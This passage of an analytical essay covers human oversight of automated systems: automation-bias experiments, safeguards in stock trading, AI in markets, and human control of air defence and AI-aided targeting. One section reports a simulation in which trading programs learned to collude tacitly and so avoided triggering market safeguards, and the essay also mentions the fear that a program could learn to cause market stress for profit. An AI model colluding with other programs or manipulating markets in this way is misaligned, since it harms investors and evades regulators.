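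Parasuraman and Bahri's team also tested a version of Bainbridge's advice to let operators work by hand for part of each shift. Another 24 young adults alternated between ten-minute periods of manual and automated control. Automating one task generally improved performance on the others, and the researchers found no lasting loss of skill when people resumed doing the task by hand. Ten minutes is too short for skills to fade, so the experiment does not resolve Bainbridge's concern about long periods of monitoring. Even in these short periods, people noticed only a quarter to a half of the small deviations in the automated task.

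In the experiment on two-person crews, training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey write in their review that training cannot prevent automation bias, which seems too pessimistic about commission errors. The difference makes sense because a trained person can question an instruction on the screen, but has no cue to start checking when a system fails silently, as happened with the IFF fault on Gettysburg.

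Mosier and colleagues made some of the airline pilots in their experiment answerable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. The experiment therefore gives managers little reason to expect that making supervisors answerable for a machine's mistakes will lead them to check it more carefully.

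## Limits, halts and kill switches in today's markets

In 2026, several defences protect share trading from mistaken orders. The firm sending an order checks its price and size, and can switch off the program that produced it. The exchange blocks trades too far from recent prices, and all exchanges halt trading if the whole market falls far enough. If a mistaken trade still goes through, the exchange may cancel it. Most of these defences work automatically, which makes sense given how often supervisors in the laboratory missed a machine's errors, but people choose the limits and maintain the software that enforces them.

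### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The main American rule on pre-trade controls is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Under the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a broker that trades directly on an exchange, or lets customers do so, must have documented controls that limit its financial risk. The controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear mistaken because of their price, size or duplication of earlier orders. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, says in its guidance *Market Access Rule* that this certification is based on periodic tests.

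The European Union's equivalent is RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. RTS 6 is more specific than the American rule. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their algorithms before using them, be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and have monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. They must also assess their own compliance every year. Britain kept the standard after leaving the EU, according to *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

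Pre-trade controls stop a single absurd order more reliably than a long series of ordinary-looking ones, and they miss errors that begin after the check, as Knight's did. Both sets of rules let each firm set its own numerical limits.

The market access rule was already in force when Knight's router failed in August 2012. Knight had controls, reviewed them, and produced a chief executive's certificate that year, but the SEC found that the certificate did not state that the controls complied with the rule. Knight's reviews had not covered a faulty router, so the reviews and certificate did nothing to prevent the accident.

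Rules can still help by pushing firms to build controls and giving regulators grounds to punish those that don't. Citigroup's hard blocks, the kind of control RTS 6 requires, stopped more than half the value of its mistyped basket. But a firm can only find out whether its limits would stop a runaway router by testing them with runaway orders.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the Order Protection Rule, which generally stops a venue from trading at a worse price than another venue is displaying, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). The market access rule's limits on capital, price and size would probably stay, because another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *SEC proposes landmark rollback of core regulation* (2026), lists that rule only among those that need conforming amendments.

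### What British supervisors found in 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) assessed ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, against RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on the servers that send out their orders, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm, whereas Knight had no check at that point.

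Most of the weaknesses concerned the people who ran or oversaw the controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the controls. Some compliance staff understood the controls or the algorithms too poorly to challenge the traders, and some firms that bought algorithms from outside did not know how the supplier had developed them. Other firms tested their algorithms in too few kinds of market. Self-assessments sometimes left out whole parts of RTS 6, such as the outsourcing of IT. In some cases, a few staff had to handle a large number of alerts about possible market abuse.

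The review does not give the number of firms with each weakness. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will fix a problem, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Its staff worked from the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. This is a reasonable way to check whether a control exists and who is responsible for it, but a poor way to find controls that are missing because nobody thought of them. The sample also left out big banks such as Citigroup.

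### Switching a program off

A kill switch doesn't undo share purchases a program has already made, and it can leave a firm exposed if it cancels one half of a hedge. Someone usually has to decide to use it, and people are slow to stop a system when they don't yet understand the fault.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) faced this decision on 8 July 2015, when customers began to lose their connections. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC, NYSE American LLC* (2018) records that internal alerts began at 10:45 a.m. and that by 11:14 the fault had reached 22 of the 25 main trading units. The exchange's president ordered a halt at about 11:27. It took effect five minutes later, about 47 minutes after the first alerts, which is roughly how long Knight's accident lasted.

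Staff can also halt more trading than they intend. On 31 March 2015, NYSE Arca meant to suspend trading in 134 securities on its own systems only. Its staff followed the wrong procedure from their manual and stopped trading in those securities on every American exchange for about 20 minutes. An automatic limit on a firm's position avoids such errors because nobody has to make a decision or find the right command.

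### Price bands for single shares

After the 2010 flash crash, American exchanges set up Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), a joint plan to stop individual shares from trading at abnormal prices. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that a central data system averages a share's trades over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, so a share that averages $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the best offer to sell drops to $95, traders have 15 seconds to buy those shares or cancel the offer. Otherwise trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

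In 2025 share prices reached a band about 97,000 times, and trading paused 10,763 times. Nearly nine in ten of these episodes therefore ended within 15 seconds, without a pause. The exchanges concluded that the bands needed no adjustment, but their figures cannot show how prices would have moved without the bands.

The bands move with the price, so they stop sudden moves but not gradual ones. Suppose a share falls by 1 per cent a minute and trades arrive evenly. The five-minute average used to set the bands lags the price by about two and a half minutes, and the system updates the bands only when the average has moved by at least 1 per cent. The price stays within about 4 per cent of the average, so it can fall 26 per cent in half an hour without touching the bands. The bands also protect other investors more than the firm at fault, since a runaway program can keep buying for as long as the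 price stays inside them.

Protection against sudden price moves will be looser at night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which the exchanges expect to introduce on 6 December 2026. For most shares the bands will be 20 per cent either way, with no automatic pause. The exchange that lists a share can halt it for the rest of the night if it thinks this necessary. The SEC reasons that wide bands let prices adjust when few people are trading, and brokers' overnight venues already use 20 per cent. But a mistyped order could push a $100 share down to $80, and trading would then pause only if staff on duty at the listing exchange decided to halt it.

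### The 1,278 pauses of 24 August 2015

LULD was severely tested on 24 August 2015, after Chinese shares fell by more than 8 per cent overnight. SPY, the fund that holds the S&P 500, was down more than 5 per cent before New York opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, with many of the pauses in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. NYSE's own safeguards against sell-offs had kept nearly half of the underlying shares from starting to trade there at the open, as InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes. Traders therefore lacked the prices they needed to value the funds.

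NYSE Arca, which listed most of the funds, had 999 of the pauses, and 697 of those were repeats in securities that had already paused. The SEC blamed many of the repeats partly on a second safeguard, a price limit in the auctions Arca held to restart trading after each pause. The limit kept the auction price within 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the last trade, depending on the price of the security.

Suppose a fund last traded at $30 and investors now think it is worth $25. An auction with no price limit would reopen it at $25 after one pause. With a 2 per cent limit, the fund reopens at $29.40 with many sell orders unfilled. Those orders push the price down 5 per cent to $27.93, the edge of the new band, and trading pauses again. The fund reopens at $27.37, falls to $26.00 and pauses a third time before it can reach $25.

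Each safeguard made sense on its own, as did many of the trading rules that combined badly in 2010. Arca's published rules did not mention the limits on reopening auctions, so other firms could not have learned from the rules how the two safeguards would interact.

### The four market-wide halts of March 2020

All American stock exchanges stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless the fall comes in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20 per cent fall ends trading until the next day. Before 2020 there had been only one market-wide halt, in 1997, according to Westlaw Journal's *2020 Hindsight* (2020). As the pandemic spread that year, there were four in eight trading days. The times and closing prices come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

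| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt (New York time) | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | down 12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | down 5.2% |

The working group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading firms. It concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and its data show that quoted prices became steadier after trading resumed. On three of the four days, the index still closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This is weak evidence against halts, because a halt gives buyers time to arrive but cannot make shares worth more.

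The paper *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after reopening and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that the halts helped on balance, which is plausible, although four halts in one crisis are a small sample.

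A badly chosen threshold for halting trading can make a fall in prices worse, because traders rush to sell before the halt begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 with a first threshold of 5 per cent. It suspended them after four trading days, two of which had ended early.

In March 2020, halting futures trading still depended on people. CME Group, which runs the market for E-Mini futures, did not receive the exchanges' automatic halt messages. Its staff waited for the announcement on a conference call and then stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late each time. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. This did no obvious harm, but programs can trade far more than that in a minute, as they did in 2010.

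### Cancelled trades

Exchanges can cancel trades made at prices far from the rest of the market, as they did after the 2010 crash. They decide mainly by price, so a firm that makes a huge mistake at ordinary prices has to keep the trades. After Knight's accident, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks.

Cancelling trades can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose an investor buys shares at a mistaken price of $60 and sells them at $80. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the investor has sold shares he doesn't own and must buy them back at the current price.

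### The morning NYSE skipped its auctions

On 24 January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) skipped the opening auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The auction gathers the waiting orders for each security and finds one price for them. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) traces the failure to the previous evening, when staff started the backup trading system for maintenance. They later sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running.

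An automatic check at about 11 p.m. could have caught this. It failed because the maintenance was unfinished and the backup was still on. Staff knew about the maintenance, assumed it explained the failure, and marked the check as resolved without asking a supervisor.

Overnight, both systems tried to connect to the central feed that publishes share prices. For the 2,824 securities, the backup connected first and sent leftover quotes with a price of zero. Another NYSE program read these quotes from the feed and recorded that the securities had already been quoted that day. Staff found the backup running, shut it down at 1:48 a.m. and restarted the main system, but it picked up the same false records. By about 3:33, staff believed they had fixed everything.

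The main system treated an earlier quote as proof that the opening auction had taken place, so at 9:30 it went straight to ordinary trading. Some first trades were far from the right price, and LULD used those trades to set its first bands, so the bands were wrong too. Trading paused in 84 securities almost at once. At 9:48 NYSE announced that all systems were working. Its screens showed whether a share was open, but nothing showed whether an auction had opened it. Staff did not find the cause until 10:09.

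The defences did limit the damage. The pauses led to new auctions that reopened the 84 securities, and exchanges cancelled more than 4,000 trades. NYSE paid its members over $5.77 million for their losses. Three years later, it agreed to a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Regulation SCI, an American rule, requires exchanges to have written procedures for keeping critical systems sound and detecting their failures. NYSE had such procedures, but none for checking that its auctions had run. It has since added that check, and a second person must now approve any decision to override a failed check. Regulation SCI does not cover ordinary brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

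### The case for automated markets

Automation has made ordinary trading cheaper. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automatic quotes in 2003. The exchange added them for one group of shares after another, so the researchers could compare shares that had the new system with shares that did not yet. More algorithmic trading narrowed the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, most clearly for large companies. Someone who buys 1,000 shares and later sells them loses about $100 to the spread if it is ten cents, and $20 if it is two cents.

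Americans traded roughly six billion shares a day in 2012, so saving investors a tenth of a cent per share would add up to $6 million a day and equal Knight's $460 million loss in about 77 trading days. Part of that money came out of human dealers' profits, so society as a whole gained less than investors did.

The evidence on whether high-speed trading steadies prices is more mixed. Joel Hasbrouck and Gideon Saar found that short-term price volatility was lower when high-speed trading was more active. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders tended to trade against sudden jumps in a single share, which steadies its price, but that this support failed when several shares jumped at once. Investors therefore lose some of the benefit in the conditions that regulators designed the halts for.

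### What AI adds

Most of the programs in the accidents followed rules that people had written, whereas a machine-learning program works out its own rules from data. Trading firms use machine learning to forecast prices, read news and decide how to split orders. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in October 2024 that AI had featured in more than half of patent applications on algorithmic trading each year since 2020, up from 19 per cent in 2017. Patent applications are a better guide to what firms are working on than to what they use.

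It is harder to measure how much AI acts without human approval. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 55 per cent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The survey covered banks and insurers as well as trading firms, and AI has improved a lot since. Approval is also a poor dividing line in trading, because even a simple execution algorithm sends its small orders without anyone approving them.

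Regulators mainly fear that firms using similar models will trade alike. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that firms relying on the same few models and data suppliers could all buy or sell together. If ten firms use the same model, and it is wrong about the market on one day in a hundred, all ten will be wrong on that day. Ten models with that error rate would practically never all be wrong on the same day if their errors were independent.

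There is little measured evidence of this so far. The IMF found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed funds took more than a year, and that the AI-driven funds traded more heavily during the March 2020 market turmoil. This fits the fear of herding, but such funds hold only a small part of the market. In April 2025 the Bank of England also raised the possibility that a program could learn to profit from market stress and act to cause it, but the Bank did not claim to have seen this happen.

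The other common fear is that AI will make decisions nobody can explain. In the 2024 survey, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. A trader who cannot tell why a program is selling may hesitate to use the kill switch, because the program might be right. An automatic limit on the firm's position stops an AI program as reliably as any other, whether or not anyone can explain its decisions.

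### Programs that learn to collude

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several programs had private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how heavily to trade on it. Heavy trading moves the price, which reveals the information and reduces every program's profit. The invented figures below show one program's profit against a single rival.

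| | Rival trades lightly | Rival trades heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Program trades lightly | $10 | $4 |
| Program trades heavily | $14 | $7 |

Heavy trading pays more whatever the rival does, so competing programs should end up with $7 each. Dou and colleagues found that their programs often settled on lighter trading and earned the larger profits. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could not communicate.

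The programs came to collude in two ways. In calm markets, a program could detect from the price when a rival had traded heavily, and it learned to respond by trading heavily itself for a while, which made it unprofitable to break the pattern of light trading. In noisier markets, the programs colluded because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that lost money by chance when trading heavily avoided doing so from then on. When all the programs shared this flaw, they all traded lightly.

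The study shows that such collusion is possible, but not that it happens on real exchanges. Its programs were simple and faced the same few rivals for a very long time, whereas trading firms keep changing their programs. If it did happen, regulators would struggle to prove it, because competition law usually requires an agreement between firms. Other investors would get slightly worse prices every day, but the price bands and halts would not be triggered because prices would never jump.

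## Human control of today's air defence and AI-aided targeting

An air-defence crew cannot pause an incoming missile to find out what has gone wrong, as a stock exchange can by halting trading for 15 minutes. Armed forces therefore depend more on rules about who may fire and on training operators to question the computer's output.

### What changed after 2003

In wartime, Patriot units work under the Air Force's operational control. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, a battery could then engage a target only when the Air Force specifically authorised it. The rule addressed a weakness seen in the Tornado shootdown, when the crew fired in self-defence with almost no view of the wider airspace. An Air Force controller is more likely to have that view.

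But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the rule removed Patriot from combat. The batteries had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so nobody learned what harm this might have done. The Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The Army also increased oversight of engagement decisions and added situations like those of 2003 to its training. Instructors began encouraging trainees to query the system to confirm or reject a classification, and showed them how. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong.

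Hawley reported that crew training was not substantially longer than before and that most of the changes were additions to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. The interviews that Drzymala and colleagues published two years later also pointed to poor understanding of the system.

Hawley also wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested upgrades to Patriot's software. They were most common when a test went off script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for. Such tests are harder than routine ones, but also more like war. He gives no count of tests or incidents, so we can't tell whether crews were doing better than in 2003.

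He argues that known problems survive because of the order of steps in the Pentagon's weapons development. Officials write detailed requirements first, and most of the serious evaluation comes just before a formal milestone, when the system is nearly complete. By then there is rarely time or money to redesign it. If a test shows that operators misunderstand a display, the cheapest remaining remedy may be more training.

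### Patriot and Aegis compared

The Navy has a similar system, Aegis, but has used it differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Aegis with Patriot. Aegis crews automate tasks by switching on sets of preset rules, which the Navy calls doctrines.

| What the system does | Patriot | Aegis |
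|---|---|---|
| Identifies tracks | Automatic identification mode | Separate doctrines for IFF queries, identification and removing false tracks |
| Picks out threats and waits for a person to engage | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" doctrine |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine |

Crews on either system can also identify tracks by hand. Aegis crews have somewhat finer control because they can switch on each of the three identification doctrines separately. For example, they could automate IFF queries in one area and still decide for themselves what each track is. Hawley's complaint that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-none therefore applies less to Aegis.

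The larger differences were in instructions and staffing. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army leaned towards trusting the system and the Navy towards trusting people, and that both approaches can end in disaster, as the 2003 accidents and Flight 655 showed.

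They also write that in some of the 2003 accidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrongly identified track. That is consistent with the Tornado's loss, but not with Hawley's account of the F/A-18, in which the batteries were in automatic mode. If they are right, requiring approval for each shot did not prevent accidents when crews had learned to approve shots routinely.

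The comparison rests on manuals and a few famous accidents, and it does not measure how often crews of either system make mistakes. A Patriot battery may have to stop ballistic missiles with few people and poor communications, while a cruiser has a large crew and usually other ships nearby. Some of the difference in how the two services use automation probably comes from these different jobs rather than from their attitudes to machines.

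The crew of the Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets a month after the comparison came out. Investigators found that they had relied too heavily on the ship's equipment. If Navy training produced sceptical crews, this one should have been wary of a missing IFF signal. A service can use its manuals to teach crews to doubt their equipment and still deploy a crew that does not know which of its systems is broken.

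Crews following the 1991 manual could still shoot at the wrong aircraft, even though they were meant to doubt the IFF equipment. If an aircraft did not answer IFF, they were to get as many air units as possible to look at it, but if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Hurried crews were therefore to treat a missing reply as reliable. The manual was 33 years old by the time of the Gettysburg accident, and the crew may never have seen it, but they followed much the same reasoning.

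### What American policy requires

The main American policy on automated weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised it in January 2023.

The 2023 edition calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can stop it. Patriot therefore counts as autonomous in automatic mode, but only as semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode, because a person then chooses each target.

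The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not say what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the American government said that this depends on the weapon and the situation. It also said that human judgment requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander who switches a battery to automatic because 20 missiles are approaching has exercised judgment in this sense, even if nobody approves each shot.

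Other parts of the policy are more concrete. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. According to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the directive also requires testing, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status. A display that leaves a crew unaware that IFF has failed, as on Gettysburg, seems to fall short of that requirement.

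A Pentagon directive normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is used. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems, such as Patriot and Aegis, that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable, since these weapons are decades old and protect people from missiles, but it removes the extra review from the type of weapon with the best-documented accidents.

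The policy's stated aim is to reduce "unintended engagements". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the 2012 definition, which covers harm to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". The F/A-18 case clearly qualifies, since nobody meant to hit an aircraft. Flight 655 is harder to classify, because Captain Rogers intended to hit the aircraft he fired at but had misidentified it. Anyone counting unintended engagements would have to decide whether to include cases of mistaken identity, and a count that excludes them will miss much of the danger.

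In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, now also called the Secretary of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The memorandum also ordered a yearly review to keep up with AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive had no specific testing protocols for AI, which the revision could add.

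CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum leaves accountability for military AI with the chain of command instead of outside regulators. Commanders understand the weapons and can act quickly on what they learn. They also decide what to disclose, and the Pentagon has kept its main investigations of the 2003 accidents secret for more than 20 years. Britain's regulators, by contrast, published an almost minute-by-minute account of Citigroup's errors, so other banks could check their own systems for the same faults.

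### Whether the operator's control is real

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that human control of air defence has already lost much of its meaning. As armed forces automated more of each engagement, they left operators with a small task that people perform badly. An operator remains at the console, so officials can say that a human is in control. Bode and Watts think real control requires an operator who understands how the system selects targets, knows what is happening around it and has a genuine chance to question its choices.

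Hawley, who spent his career inside the system they criticise, reached a similar conclusion. American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that he says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, developers and commanders think little more than "a warm body" at the controls satisfies it.

The usual reply is that a mass attack leaves no time for anything more. Suppose 30 missiles come within range over two minutes, and an operator needs ten seconds to consider each one:

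120 ÷ 10 = 12 missiles considered

The other 18 arrive before anyone has looked at them. A second operator working just as fast would raise the total to 24, and six would still get through. Hawley accepts this argument despite his criticisms.

The reply justifies automatic fire during a mass attack, but not in the long periods between attacks. A crew could stay in semi-automatic mode and switch to automatic only when many missiles are coming. This works only if someone recognises the attack in time and everyone knows which mode the system is in, which the tactical director in the F/A-18 accident did not.

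Commanders can also limit automatic fire to certain kinds of target. The batteries in the F/A-18 accident were set to fire automatically only at ballistic missiles. This limit protects an aircraft that the computer has classified as an aircraft, but not when the computer reports a ballistic missile that does not exist.

Bode and Watts are right that an operator often has little control over a single shot. But people have considerable control before the shooting starts, when they choose the mode, the area and the features that mark a track as hostile. Trading firms similarly set limits before the market opens. This earlier control works only if someone fits the criteria to local conditions, and nobody had done that for the criteria that the Tornado matched.

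### Accidents in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States began its strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Several accidents over the following months involved air defences or friendly fire, but none is yet good evidence about automation.

Before dawn on 9 March, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. U.S. Central Command said that day that an Iranian drone had struck a residential area. Nearly two weeks later, Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot missile had been involved, according to Military Times' *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). Bahrain's spokesperson said the missile had intercepted a drone in mid-air and saved lives, but neither government had produced evidence of a drone.

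Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, studied satellite images and a video of the launch. They concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that the interceptor came from an American-operated battery, and thought that its explosion at low altitude had caused most of the damage. In the video, the missile flies low towards the neighbourhood and disappears behind a building. The three analysts worked out that it was then about 240 metres above sea level and between 1,000 and 1,700 metres short of the damaged homes. A flash followed 1.3 seconds later. To reach the homes in that time, the missile would have needed an average speed between:

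1,000 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 770 metres a second

1,700 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1,300 metres a second

Both speeds are below the about 1,500 metres a second that a Patriot reaches when its motor burns out on a normal flight. Lower speeds are expected while a missile is still accelerating through dense air near the ground, so the timing supports an explosion over the homes.

Mint reports that the analysts could not say with confidence why the missile exploded. They thought it might have been aimed at a low-flying drone, in which case both could have blown up together, much as Bahrain says. They called such an attempt "irresponsible" because it would have endangered people in their homes. But they found no drone debris and considered a drone strike on the neighbourhood less likely than damage from the Patriot itself.

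No public evidence shows which mode the battery was in, who authorised the shot or whether the computer misclassified anything. If the crew did fire at a real drone, the computer may have worked correctly. The question would then be whether the battery should have been allowed to fire so low across a residential area, which commanders could have decided before the war.

A week earlier, on 2 March, three American F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait, and all six airmen ejected safely. American officials first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a missile battery. Preliminary findings later reported in the press pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 whose pilot may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were reportedly entering Kuwait's airspace (Ryan, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*). *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga,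 2026) reported that, by September, Congressional Research Service data listed all three as friendly-fire losses. This supports the friendly-fire explanation but does not establish why the pilot fired.

On 4 December an American F-16 went down near Iran. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, wrote the next day that another American fighter was believed to have shot it down. If these early accounts hold up, fighters shot down four friendly aircraft in the war with no automated battery involved, which would show that pilots who pick their own targets can also misidentify them.

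Failing to fire can be worse than firing by mistake. In the first days of the war, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command centre in Kuwait. *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (MPR News, 2026) cites an official who told the Associated Press that an Army investigation found the drone had evaded the defences. The investigation did not assign blame, according to KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026). Stricter rules on firing might have saved the F-15Es, which were also lost in Kuwait at the start of the war, but such rules generally make it easier for a drone to get through.

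### Approving a list of targets

Air-defence crews respond to objects that seem to be attacking them, while targeting staff choose what their own side will attack. AI tools now suggest many of those targets. The Maven Smart System, a well-known American example made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map. Image-recognition programs mark objects that look like military equipment, and a person accepts or rejects each one before it goes forward as a possible target.

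Few public figures show how long people take to approve a target. Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) quotes an American targeting officer who described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." He estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which would cut his average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

Suppose one proposed target in 20 is wrong, and an officer who spends two minutes on each target catches two-thirds of the errors. The last column gives the share of errors he must catch at the faster pace to let through the same number of errors per hour.

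| Targets reviewed per hour | Wrong targets proposed | Wrong targets approved | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 80 | 4 | 0.5 | 88% |

The person approving targets would have to become much better at spotting errors while spending less than half as long on each target. If he were only as good at spotting errors as before, he would approve 1.3 wrong targets an hour. He would also approve many more correct ones, which is why commanders want the tool.

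Manson also reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. These figures are old for AI software and may no longer apply. They also do not show how many wrong targets, such as lorries mistaken for tanks, reach the list for the reviewer to catch. Some of the errors may be tanks that the program overlooked, which add nothing to the list.

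Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024) quotes anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had used an AI system to mark people as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers put the system's error rate at about 10 per cent. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot verify either account, but 20 seconds is too short to check much beyond what is already on the screen.

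Lack of time is a weaker excuse for hasty review in AI-aided targeting than in air defence, where a missile crew may have only seconds because the enemy has already fired. A building will usually still be there in an hour, so a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on it is hurrying because someone wants more targets. Staff may have good reason to hurry over mobile launchers, which can leave within minutes.

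More time would not help if the data behind the list were wrong. On the first day of the strikes on Iran, a missile or bomb hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Two American sources told Reuters that Pentagon investigators believed American forces were probably responsible, possibly because of outdated targeting data. Old data can mislead a human planner as easily as a program, so the strike is not evidence that AI failed. But a reviewer who sees only a location and a label cannot tell that the label is years out of date. The list should at least show when somebody last checked each entry and against what source.

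American policy regulates these tools less strictly than weapons that fire by themselves, because a person approves each target and the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon therefore does not cover them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense when staff nearly always accept the software's recommendations, because the software then largely determines what they attack. Applying the same rule to every map and database that targeting staff use would be excessive, so a revised rule would need to base coverage on how much the software decides.

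The Pentagon plans for AI to do more than draw up target lists for human approval. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Patriot's terms, this is a move from semi-automatic to automatic mode. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

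A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the April doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a further step towards that future on 30 September, when he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply them.

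## How far human error explains the accidents and whether the lesson carries over to AI

In a broad sense, human error explains every accident described so far, because people wrote the rules, installed the software, trained the crews and set the limits. But the same is true of every accident with any machine, so this explanation doesn't help prevent the next one. People who study accidents have given four main answers to the more practical question of whose decisions to change.

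| Explanation | Prediction | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
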